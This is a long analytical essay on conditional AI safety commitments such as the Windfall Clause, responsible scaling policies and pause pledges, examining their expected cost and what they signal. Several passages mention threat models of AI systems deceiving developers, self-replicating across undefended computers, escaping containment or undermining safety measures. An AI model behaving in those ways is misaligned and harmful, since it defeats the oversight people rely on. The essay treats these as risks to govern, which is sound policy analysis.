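# AI Safety Promises That Bind Only in Cases the Promiser Thinks Will Not Happen

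## What is a commitment that binds only in an unlikely case?

A conditional commitment is a promise of the form "if X happens, we will do Y". Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made a number of these promises, and so have some governments. The promised action is usually expensive, such as halting work on a new model or giving away a large share of profits. The condition is usually something that had not happened when they made the promise, and that many people thought would not happen for a long time, if ever. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling whether a company sincerely accepts a heavy duty or accepts it only because it expects never to have to act on it, since both kinds of company can make the same promise.

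The Windfall Clause is an unusually explicit example. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous, which they defined roughly as 1% of gross world product (the total output of the world economy) in a year. Under the schedule they sketched, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the slice between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. Apple would have owed nothing in 2018, when its profits were about 0.06% of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% slice.

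Directors of an American company have a legal duty to act in the company's interest, so it is not obvious that they may sign away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that they may, because a court should value the promise on the day of signing and not in hindsight. On that day it would be "low-cost in expectation", since windfall profits are a "distinctly low-probability event". They compared the promise to the stock options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, and the options later brought in more than $5.3 billion before tax. Nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth, though the sum now looks absurd as pay for running a $100 million company. The benefits of signing the Clause (goodwill among staff, customers and governments) would begin at once.

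### Expected cost

The legal argument rests on expected cost, which is the probability of the condition multiplied by what the promise costs if the condition occurs. A company that faces a 1% chance of losing $10 billion has an expected cost of $100 million. If several outcomes are possible, the expected cost is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. Costs decades away are discounted further, because a dollar owed in 2060 is a smaller burden on a company today than a dollar owed now.

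O’Keefe and colleagues worked through an imaginary company that earns $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268 trillion (all in 2010 dollars). It would owe nothing on its first $268 billion of profit, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, so about $488 billion every year, forever. Discounting at 10% a year back to 2019 reduces that endless stream to about $65 billion. They then supposed, "optimistically", that the company had a 1% chance of ever getting there. The expected cost comes out at $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave away in that one year. (They discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.08 billion, which is still small for a large technology company.)

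This calculation depends almost entirely on the 1%. At 10%, the same promise would cost ten times as much. The group recognized this and warned that a company would become less likely to sign once it had a clear prospect of windfall profits. They called the project time-sensitive for that reason.

They also answered the objection that the Clause can't be worth much to the public if it costs companies so little. They replied in part that shareholders discount the distant future steeply, while the public should not discount, say, a permanent concentration of power as steeply. That seems right. They also argued that the Clause would reassure people even if no company ever paid. This argument is weaker, because people have reason to feel reassured only if they believe the company would pay.

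### The if-then idea in AI safety

Researchers worried about dangerous AI arrived at a promise with the same structure but a different condition. METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. The document proposed that each developer state in advance what level of ability it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop building more capable systems until its protections were strong enough.

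In one of METR's examples, a model could walk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. If the developer could not stop users from getting this help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model and let anyone with a copy run it), it would have to secure them as best it could and avoid developing further models with that ability until its security improved. For the most extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR suggested that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

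Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, described the general form of these commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He called them "if-then commitments", a name he credited to an earlier paper. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development until they are.

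Companies publish commitments of this kind in documents called safety frameworks. A safety framework sets levels of AI ability in advance, called capability thresholds, and lists the safeguards that a model at each level requires. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to produce similar documents, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment of a model, and eight included conditions for halting development. Most of these companies had therefore made some form of pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or deployment when the required safeguards are not ready.

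Much of the idea's appeal was that people could support it without agreeing about the danger. METR wrote for both people who wanted something like a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups can accept a rule under which, if the tests are accurate, a developer halts only when dangerous abilities appear. Karnofsky made the same point about timing: someone who expects a dangerous ability soon expects the commitment to produce important protections soon, while someone who thinks the ability is decades away, or will never come, expects little more than some tests.

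The two sides assign different probabilities to the same condition, so they disagree about how much the promise is likely to require. This difference is a sound basis for a deal, as it is in insurance and betting. But the sceptic agreed to the rule expecting it to require little, and if the ability turns up early, the sceptic will have to make sacrifices that were not planned for. Neither METR nor Karnofsky thought that voluntary promises would be enough at that point. METR expected them to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI", and Karnofsky wrote that no one should count on them to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Both saw them as practice for regulation.

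### The parts of the promise

A conditional commitment has a trigger (the condition X) and an obligation (the action Y). Somebody has to judge whether the trigger has occurred. Many commitments also contain a right to amend the text and an escape clause, which releases the promiser in stated circumstances.

Some triggers are easier for outsiders to check than others. The Windfall Clause's trigger is easy to check because profits appear in a company's accounts and a body such as the World Bank can supply the figure for gross world product. Triggers based on dangerous abilities are harder to check. In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.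 Nobody can run that experiment for real, so developers rely on substitutes such as written questions or laboratory tasks with harmless materials. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, chose a much cruder trigger, a score above 50% on the coding test LiveCodeBench. Anyone can check that score, but it is only loose evidence about danger.

The obligation can be strict or soft. In Karnofsky's example, a developer that cannot keep the dangerous advice away from users and the weights away from terrorists should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was less strict. If a model reached the warning level before the protections were ready, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols" to keep unprotected models from crossing the threshold. Allowing an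 alternative like this can reduce what the promiser loses by keeping the promise once the trigger occurs.

In most safety frameworks, the company itself judges whether a commitment has been triggered. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that METR excerpted in 2025, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Microsoft leaves the decision to its executive officers. A company can therefore put off its obligation by concluding that the trigger has not quite occurred, and the evidence about a model's abilities is often uncertain enough to make that conclusion defensible.

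Escape clauses mostly deal with rivals. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested letting a developer continue in some scenarios if others' work posed unacceptable risks and the developer had tried every other way to prevent them. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky also offered a shorter version, in which a company may stop following its commitment if someone not bound by it is close to building more capable models. METR's version is harder to abuse, because telling a government that its product is dangerous would seriously hurt a company.

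The right to amend gets less attention than the escape clause but may matter more. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provided for updates. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. Some revision is sensible, since the science of testing AI models is young and early drafts contain mistakes. But a company can also use revision to drop a promise before the trigger occurs, without technically breaking it. Magic's policy explicitly lets the company raise the test score that triggers its obligations, with its board's approval. A company's amendment cost is what it loses by changing or withdrawing a promise in this way. California's Senate Bill 53 raises it slightly for large developers, who must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

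### Four kinds of trigger

The promises that matter here fall into four kinds, according to what sets them off.

- Capability reached: if a model shows a named dangerous ability, the developer strengthens its safeguards or stops.
- Rival ahead: if another project comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), the promiser stops competing and helps, as OpenAI pledged in its Charter.
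- Extreme profits: if the company earns vastly more than any company before it, it shares the money, as in the Windfall Clause.
- Others act too: if rivals accept the same restraint, the promiser slows down or stops as well.

The promiser has more control over some of these triggers than others. A company that builds increasingly capable models is working to bring the capability trigger closer, and usually the profit trigger too. It has much less control over whether a rival gets ahead or agrees to slow down.

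### Two ways for a promise to be cheap

Once a promise is triggered, the promiser can keep it, at an honouring cost H, or break it, at a breach cost B, which is whatever it then loses in reputation, in court or through staff who leave. A company that cares only about its own losses will choose the smaller cost. If the trigger has probability p, the expected cost of making the promise is therefore about p × min(H, B).

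Two hypothetical companies would each lose $10 billion by keeping a safety promise. The first has signed an enforceable contract that has a 1% chance of being triggered. Breaking it would cost $15 billion, so the company would keep it, and the expected cost is $100 million. The second has published a loosely worded policy that has a 50% chance of being triggered. The company could ignore the policy at the cost of $20 million worth of bad press, so the expected cost is only $10 million, even though the policy is fifty times as likely to be triggered as the contract.

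The Windfall Clause was meant to cost a company little in expectation, only because its trigger is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that it would bind as an ordinary contract if the recipient took on duties in return, and that it would bind even as a pure gift because American courts favour enforcing promises to charity. They were less sure that it could be enforced once payment was due. A company that owed windfall money would by definition be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might defeat legal challenges or put pressure on judges and lawmakers, so the penalty for breaking the promise could shrink just when the trigger occurred.

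A safety framework can also fail to bind a company because outsiders cannot tell whether the company has broken it, so breaking it would do little harm to the company's reputation, however likely the trigger is. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described newer and fuller frameworks from five leading companies as still having "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

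## Did the promisers think the triggers were far off?

The Windfall Clause was cheap to sign because windfall profits were unlikely. The same reasoning largely does not explain Anthropic's promise to pause if it built a dangerous enough model. Anthropic has said more than most AI companies about its expectations, and when it made the promise, its chief executive was publicly predicting that AI would have dangerous abilities within two or three years, though a company can expect such abilities soon and still expect never to pause.

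### Three reasons to expect no pause

A developer might think that the dangerous capability will not arrive within any period worth planning for. It might think that the capability will arrive but the required safeguards will be ready, so work can continue under stricter rules. Or it might think that governments will have stepped in by then, so it will not have to make the decision alone. A developer with any one of these beliefs would expect to give up little by promising to pause.

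Leaving governments aside for a moment, the chance of having to pause is a product of two numbers:

P(pause) = P(threshold reached) × P(safeguards missing, given that the threshold is reached)

Suppose a company thinks it has a 60% chance of building a model that crosses the threshold, and a 5% chance of lacking the safeguards if it does. The chance of a pause is 0.6 × 0.05, or 3%. If its engineers then report that the safeguards are much harder to build than expected, and the 5% rises to 90%, the chance of a pause becomes 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. If a pause would cost $10 billion and the company would go through with it, the expected cost rises from $300 million to $5.4 billion, even though the forecast of capabilities has not changed.

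If the company is also 80% confident that regulation will set the same rule for every company by then, the 54% falls to about 11%. Where the law applies, the company might still have to stop, but so would its rivals, and its own promise would add little to what the law already required.

The first two numbers also tend to move together, because safeguards take time to build and are more likely to be missing if the capability arrives early. Someone who expects slow progress might put the chance of reaching the threshold this decade at 20% and the chance that safeguards will be missing at 10%, which gives 2%. Someone who expects fast progress might put both at 80%, which gives 64%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 4 for the capability and 32 for the pause.

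### What Anthropic expected in 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory safety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the security measures in place.

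Anthropic thought it might reach ASL-3 soon. It expected its promises for that level to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant "in the next year or two", and it saw a real risk that the next generation of models would qualify. It also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In line with its forecast, it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, twenty months after publishing the policy. It did not have to pause because it had the protections ready, so a company can reach a threshold and still find that its promise demands fairly little.

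In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a podcast interview from a month before the policy came out, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei when he expected something like human-level AI. Amodei thought that a model that seemed like a generally well-educated person in a conversation of about an hour could be two or three years away. He said the main thing that might prevent it was a slowdown for safety, whether companies chose it or governments imposed it. A week before the interview, he had told the US Senate that models might enable large-scale bioterrorism in two to three years. When Patel asked whether such worries were overblown, Amodei said he was not certain and that "it could be 50-50."

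Even odds within three years are far higher than the 1% that O'Keefe and colleagues assumed for their imaginary company. Patel also asked Amodei whether Anthropic could protect its model weights from a government that had made stealing them its top priority. Amodei said no, and that the government "would succeed."

Public statements are imperfect evidence of private belief, since a chief executive who predicts powerful AI soon may also be trying to attract investors and staff. Anthropic's policy called for an internal forecast, before each training run, of how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. Those forecasts would be better evidence, but they were meant for executives and the board. Outsiders can only check whether public statements are consistent, and Amodei's have been. In a transcript on Singju Post, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz told him that, according to more than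 two dozen people who had known, worked with or competed against him, he had about the shortest timelines of any major lab leader. In January, Fortune (2026) reported on an essay in which Amodei predicted AI as capable as all humans within two years.

### The level that Anthropic left undefined

ASL-4 is a better candidate for a trigger that seemed distant. Anthropic promised to pause there too if its safeguards fell short, but it did not define which abilities would count or which safeguards it would need. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written after the policy, Anthropic told the British government that it had not done so because ASL-4 and higher levels were "too far from present systems". Anthropic therefore seems to have expected that it would not have to pause at ASL-4 soon.

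A rival explanation is that nobody yet knew what to specify. Anthropic wrote in the policy that definitions of all the future levels "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". Scientists can study the most dangerous germs in the biosafety system, but nobody had built an ASL-4 model. Anthropic expected its ideas to change with practical experience of the lower levels and admitted that it did not know the right safeguards.

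The two explanations are hard to distinguish, because nobody can test a system that is still far off. Some details favour the second. Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 before it first trained ASL-3 models, which it thought might be only a year or two away. It also published a rough sketch of the ASL-4 safeguards. Stealing the model should be prohibitively costly, even for a state helped by many employees and the model itself. Anthropic would need positive evidence that the model would not try to undermine its safety measures, and outside auditors should check the arrangements. The security alone would probably require new research and "multiple years of advance planning". A company that thought ASL-4 was decades away would have had little reason to start on this in 2023.

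"Too far from present systems" describes a gap in capability, which may close in a short time. Amodei told Patel that he expected spending on the largest models to rise about 100-fold. He thought AI might reach several thresholds at different times, including taking over AI research from humans and enabling weapons of mass destruction, but suspected that "they will all come within a few years".

A careful reader in 2023 could have worked out from these statements that a pause at ASL-4 was quite likely, because the capability might be a few years away and the security needed several years of planning that had barely begun.

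Part of the answer seems to be that Anthropic expected the promise to help produce the safeguards. It told the British government that the rule "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", because solving them would let the company go on building larger models. Anthropic also recognised that a single company might be unable to defend its models against hostile states. According to the news site AiNews, it expected governments to notice the emerging risks as AI advanced and to work with companies on joint protections. The beliefs that safeguards will be ready and that regulation will decide are both compatible with expecting powerful AI very soon.

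They also turned out to be the weak points. By early 2026 Anthropic had found that it could not achieve the top level of security, while Amodei's view of capabilities had hardly changed. When Patel interviewed him again, about three years after their first conversation, he said the technology had advanced "about as I expected", give or take a year or two. That is a large error on a forecast of two or three years, but small compared with the decades that many other people expected. This is close to the worked example above, in which a promise becomes hard to keep because the safeguards are missing, not because the capability came as a surprise.

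### What OpenAI and other forecasters expected

OpenAI's expectations are harder to determine. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model that still scored "critical" for risk after safeguards. Thirty-two months later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. It recalled that it had first published the framework "well before models approached" such a level. That describes where models stood in 2023 but doesn't show when OpenAI thought they would reach that level, since a company can write a plan early precisely because it expects to need it.

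The height of a threshold is also some evidence of how far off a company thought it was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document in December 2023 but thought its Critical thresholds were too high. A higher threshold takes longer to reach, which makes the promise easier to make. But a company that sincerely wanted to stop only for the gravest dangers would also choose a high threshold, so the choice does not settle what OpenAI believed.

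Outside the companies, many people really did think that advanced capabilities were far off. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The errors were large, including his own:

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
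| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
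| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The forecast in the last row could have made a promise look cheap. Suppose a company had promised in December 2024 to accept a pause costing $10 billion once AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million award. If the company shared the researchers' median view, it would have expected to pay in about 30 years. Discounted at 10% a year, that cost had a present value of roughly $570 million. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems 21 months later. At the same discount rate, $10 billion due in 21 months has a present value of about $8.5 billion.

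But Todd found that company leaders erred slightly in the other direction, expecting things too soon. If they said something would happen in six months, it generally happened in six to 18. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts came in between. So the people who made the promises were less likely than the people who heard them to think the triggers were far off. An outsider in 2024 who dismissed a pause commitment as no real sacrifice, because they thought dangerous AI was decades away, may have been relying on a forecast the company did not share.

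This evidence has limits. Todd's comparison covers forecasts of 2025 and 2026, after the first safety frameworks came out, and a mathematics score does not measure danger. The evidence also concerns only capabilities, and a chief executive can be right about when a model will become dangerous but badly wrong about whether the protections will be ready.

### What would someone have promised in 2020?

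*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay published online, proposes that AI companies should act as if they had written their commitments several years ago, when people thought the abilities that would trigger them were far off. The essay suggests that a person in 2020 might have written that companies should pause AI development if a model behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or shows some ability to act as an agent. According to the essay, models have since done all of these things or come close, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right protections and companies have put them fully in place.

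A person writing a promise in 2020 had no valuable product to protect, and so had little reason to set the trigger at a commercially convenient point. Such a promise would have shown almost nothing about whether the writer would accept the losses from keeping it, but it might have honestly recorded what the writer found alarming. That record would be useful, because people who get used to each small advance may stop being alarmed.

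The list is a reconstruction by someone who already knew what models had done, and with hindsight it is easy to imagine a 2020 author choosing exactly the conditions that later came true. A real author in 2020 might not have asked for a halt at "some degree of agentic capabilities", which covers a great many useful and fairly harmless programs. Lines that people drew at the time are a fairer test.

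In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In 2023 Patel told Amodei, who had co-written the announcement, that it was "laughable" to think GPT-2 could have done anything bad. Amodei replied that the announcement had described the decision as an experiment, meant to establish a habit of caution while nobody knew what was dangerous. That is a reasonable defence, but OpenAI still took the precaution over a harmless model. Patel also said that if someone had described the models of 2023 to him in 2018, he would have called them AGI, yet by 2023 he thought they clearly fell short of human level. If he had written a commitment in 2018 that applied to AGI, it might have been triggered by 2023, and he would have thought that a mistake.

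Anthropic's 2023 policy provides a more precise test. It listed five sample tasks to check for early signs of self-replication, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a simple program that spreads across undefended computers, and another was to add an administrator's page to Flask, a popular tool for building websites. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. By April 2026, on the measure in Todd's comparison, the best models could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. The tasks differ, but a model that good would very probably reach Anthropic's threshold, which required much less reliability.

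So at least one specific threshold set in advance has almost certainly been crossed, which supports the essay. But the obligation attached to it was far milder than the one the essay proposes. Anthropic could continue once it had the ASL-3 security in place. If it found on closer study that the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to dangerous, it could write a new test and resume training. It had also warned that the five tasks were placeholders that would almost certainly change.

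The essay already argues that it matters little whether models have truly met the conditions, because a developer should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof. This is a serious argument for caution, but it applies equally to someone who never imagined a promise in 2020. The imagined promise strengthens the argument only if people have since changed their conditions for bad reasons, such as commercial pressure. With GPT-2 they had a good reason, because they had seen what the model could and could not do.

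## What can an outsider learn from such a promise?

A company that makes a conditional commitment usually knows better than anyone outside it how soon it expects the condition to be met and whether it would keep its word. Outsiders have to infer both from what the company says and does. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly in job applicants, sellers, and governments close to war, and much of what they found applies to AI companies.

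### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them. Any applicant can claim to be productive, but an education is more convincing. Spence showed that this can be true even if the education teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people need less effort or money to get it than others do.

In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Workers in the first group would have to spend 1.5 to get a raise of 1, so they don't get the education. Workers in the second group spend only 0.75 for the same raise, so they do. The employer then finds that the educated workers are worth 2 and keeps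 the policy. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups, because everyone would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one.

If education were equally burdensome for both groups, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. So an act is a costly signal in the sense that matters here only if it is more burdensome for the people who would be faking.

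Spence's employer also learns how productive new employees are after hiring them, so its mistaken beliefs about them do not last. But Spence noted that an employer can be wrong indefinitely about applicants who never appear in a particular job market, because it gets no data on them. Promises with unlikely triggers are much like this exception, because if the public wrongly trusts a company to pause, nothing will correct the mistake until the trigger occurs.

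### Cheap talk

A company can write a promise with little effort or expense, so the promise may be closer to the kind of message that *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses. One party knows something and sends a message about it, and a second party acts on the message. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it has no direct consequence for the speaker, whether it is true or false. Crawford and Sobel found that cheap talk can still be informative, but the speaker in effect reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies. The listener can learn more when the two parties' interests are closer.

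In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100. A regulator thinks every score is equally likely and wants to set the level of restriction equal to the score. The company wants the level to be 10 points lower than that, and dislikes being above or below its preferred level equally. If the regulator believed exact figures from the company, a company with a score of 60 would report 50, so the regulator can't believe them.

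But the regulator can believe the company if it reports only whether its score is above or below 70. The regulator would respond to "below" with a restriction of 35 and to "above" with 85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company with a score of exactly 70 wants a restriction of 60, which is equally far from both, so a company with any other score does better by reporting truthfully. If the company instead wanted restrictions 25 points lower than the regulator did, even this crude report would be worthless, because the company would report a low score whatever the truth.

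Two people who disagree about how much weight to give a company's safety statements may be disagreeing about how far its interests differ from the public's, and they will not settle that from the wording of the statements.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A pause commitment is more than cheap talk if breaking it would hurt the company. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a government can make its intentions believable. It can sink costs, by spending money it will not get back whatever happens next, or it can tie its hands, by making a public threat or promise that it would suffer for abandoning. Education in Spence's model is a sunk cost, while a promise to pause is an attempt to tie hands. Under Fearon's definition, a government that ties its hands loses nothing by doing so if nobody challenges it.

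Marketing researchers draw the same distinction. In *No Pain, No Gain*, a review of research on how firms signal quality, Kirmani and Rao (2000) contrasted advertising, which a firm pays for whether or not its claims are true, with warranties, which hurt only a firm whose claims are false. They described warranties as "costless at the time the signal is transmitted" and thought this might make them less credible, because customers have to reason about losses that may never occur.

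In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. He called it a puzzle that real governments do not always follow this logic. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) found that bluffing is possible in a model where military mobilisation acts as both kinds of signal at once, since it costs money immediately and raises the chance of winning a war.

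Outsiders have a further reason to expect AI companies to bluff. A government can test a rival's threat by challenging it, but someone who doubts a pause commitment has to wait until the company builds a model dangerous enough to trigger the pause.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested how people judge such signals. In December 2017 he ran four experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over territory and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. In the tied-hands experiment, the penalty for backing down was 0, 2 or 10, where 10 was extremely severe. The average ratings were 4.45, 4.18 and 4.91. The small penalty did no better than no penalty (the slight drop could easily be chance), and only the large one made the threat more believable. Because the country was imaginary, the ratings show what people find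 convincing, not whether they are right. But they suggest that a company gains little trust by risking a small part of its reputation.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these ideas to AI. It classifies public commitments to test AI models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. It also uses two categories that Quek added. Instalment costs, such as the cost of continuing to verify what AI systems do, fall due later regardless of what happens. A company pays reducible costs up front but can recover them if it behaves as it said it would. CSET's examples of these include investment in AI models that are easier to interpret.

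One of CSET's three case studies concerned companies that release language models. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product, and CSET treated this as an instalment cost. Anthropic had already given something up, which a company that promises to pause in future has not yet done.

CSET defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer if it backs down. Whether a safety framework is a costly signal depends on what staff, customers, courts and governments would do after a breach, and nobody can learn that from the framework itself. CSET warned that companies may think about these consequences differently from governments. An official might take a published policy as binding while the company regards it as a description of current plans.

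### Two firms and one promise

Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to promise a pause if a model crosses some capability threshold. The promise would earn either firm $0.5 billion in goodwill. The careful firm has already built most of the safeguards, so a pause would be short and cost it $2 billion. The careless firm has built almost none, so a pause would cost it $10 billion. Breaking the promise would cost either firm $4 billion. Everyone agrees on how likely a model is to cross the threshold, but outsiders can't tell which firm is the careful one.

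Once the trigger occurs, the careful firm would honour the promise, because honouring costs it 2 and breach costs it 4. The careless firm would break the promise, because honouring costs it 10 and breach costs it 4. Each firm signs if the benefit of signing, 0.5, is more than its expected cost, p × min(H, B), where p is the trigger's probability and H and B are the costs of honouring and breach. The careful firm's expected cost is 2p, so it signs if p is below 25%. The careless firm's is 4p, so it signs if p is below 12.5%.

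| Probability of trigger | Careful firm's expected cost ($ billion) | Careless firm's expected cost ($ billion) | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.2 | Both |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.4 | Both |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.8 | Only the careful firm |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.2 | Neither |

Someone who starts out thinking that a firm is equally likely to be careful or careless should still think so after it signs at 10%. The careless firm comes out $100 million ahead in expectation by making a promise that it intends to break. At 20%, the same signature would prove that the firm is careful. At 30%, refusing to sign proves nothing, because the careful firm also refuses, although it would have kept its word. (What should happen to trust in a promise signed at 5% when the probability later rises to 30% is a separate question, since the firm cannot go back and choose again.)

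So the promise is informative only in the middle range, and many of the conditional promises companies find easiest to make will fall below that range. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) described how even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices on their own, a problem that resembles the case at the top of the table.

A harsher penalty can help distinguish the two firms. If the trigger has a 10% probability, raising the breach cost from $4 billion to $6 billion would raise the careless firm's expected cost to $0.6 billion, and it would no longer sign. The careful firm would be unaffected because it never expected to pay the penalty. But if the trigger's probability is below 5%, no penalty can distinguish them. The careless firm can limit its loss to $10 billion by pausing, so its expected cost would be less than $0.5 billion and it would still sign.

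A penalty above $10 billion would still help there, because the careless firm would sign and then keep the promise. Martin (2010) noted in *International Institutions* that scholars had often confused commitment, which changes what a party will do, with signalling, which reveals what it is already like. A large enough penalty can bind a firm to a promise about a very unlikely event, even though outsiders learn nothing about the firm's character from its signature.

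If the breach cost is instead zero, the smaller of H and B is zero for both firms, so the expected cost of signing is zero at every probability, even 100%. Both firms sign, and neither pauses when the trigger occurs, because pausing would cost at least $2 billion and breaking the promise would cost nothing. The careful firm was careful only in that a pause would cost it less, which makes no difference here. A third firm that would pause out of conviction would also sign, so an outsider could not identify it from its signature.

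This happens even when the breach cost is well above zero. At $1 billion, both firms have the same expected cost, since each plans to pay the penalty. Both sign only if the probability is below 50%, and neither would pause. An outsider can use the promise to tell these firms apart only if breaking it costs more than the $2 billion the careful firm would lose by keeping it. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003) finds something similar in a more general model, where the result comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk as the cost of misreporting becomes small.

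The example fixes the benefit of signing at $0.5 billion, but the benefit could depend on what outsiders understand. If they realized that both firms would sign, they would have less reason to reward either, and firms would gain less from empty promises. Outsiders would have to work this out by reasoning, though, because a promise that is never triggered gives them no experience to learn from.

### The warranty comparison

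A warranty is also a promise that binds only if something unlikely happens, and people generally think better of a product that has one. Suppose a washing machine costs $300 to repair. One manufacturer's machines break down 2% of the time, so a warranty costs it $6 per machine. Another's break down 20% of the time, so its warranty costs $60. If customers will pay $30 extra for a machine with a warranty, only the first manufacturer gains by offering one, so a warranty is evidence that the seller expects few breakdowns.

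Spence developed this idea in a 1977 paper on product failure. As summarised in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981), better firms offer larger warranties, and customers can infer quality from them if they know how warranties and quality are related across many competing sellers. Grossman showed that customers could draw a similar conclusion about a single seller they had never dealt with. They know that an honest seller of a good product would lose nothing by offering a full warranty, so if the seller offers less, they assume the product is worse.

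The two AI companies above agreed on the probability of the trigger but would lose different amounts by honouring the commitment. Companies could instead face the same costs and disagree on the probability, like manufacturers with the same repair cost but different chances of having to pay it. If two companies would each lose $3 billion by pausing and $4 billion by breaking their word, and signing is again worth $0.5 billion, then a company that puts the probability at 5% has an expected cost of $150 million and signs. A company that puts it at 20% has an expected cost of $600 million and does not. Anyone who knew these figures could infer from a signature that the company put the probability below about 17%. That would be valuable because outsiders rarely see a company's private forecast of dangerous capabilities.

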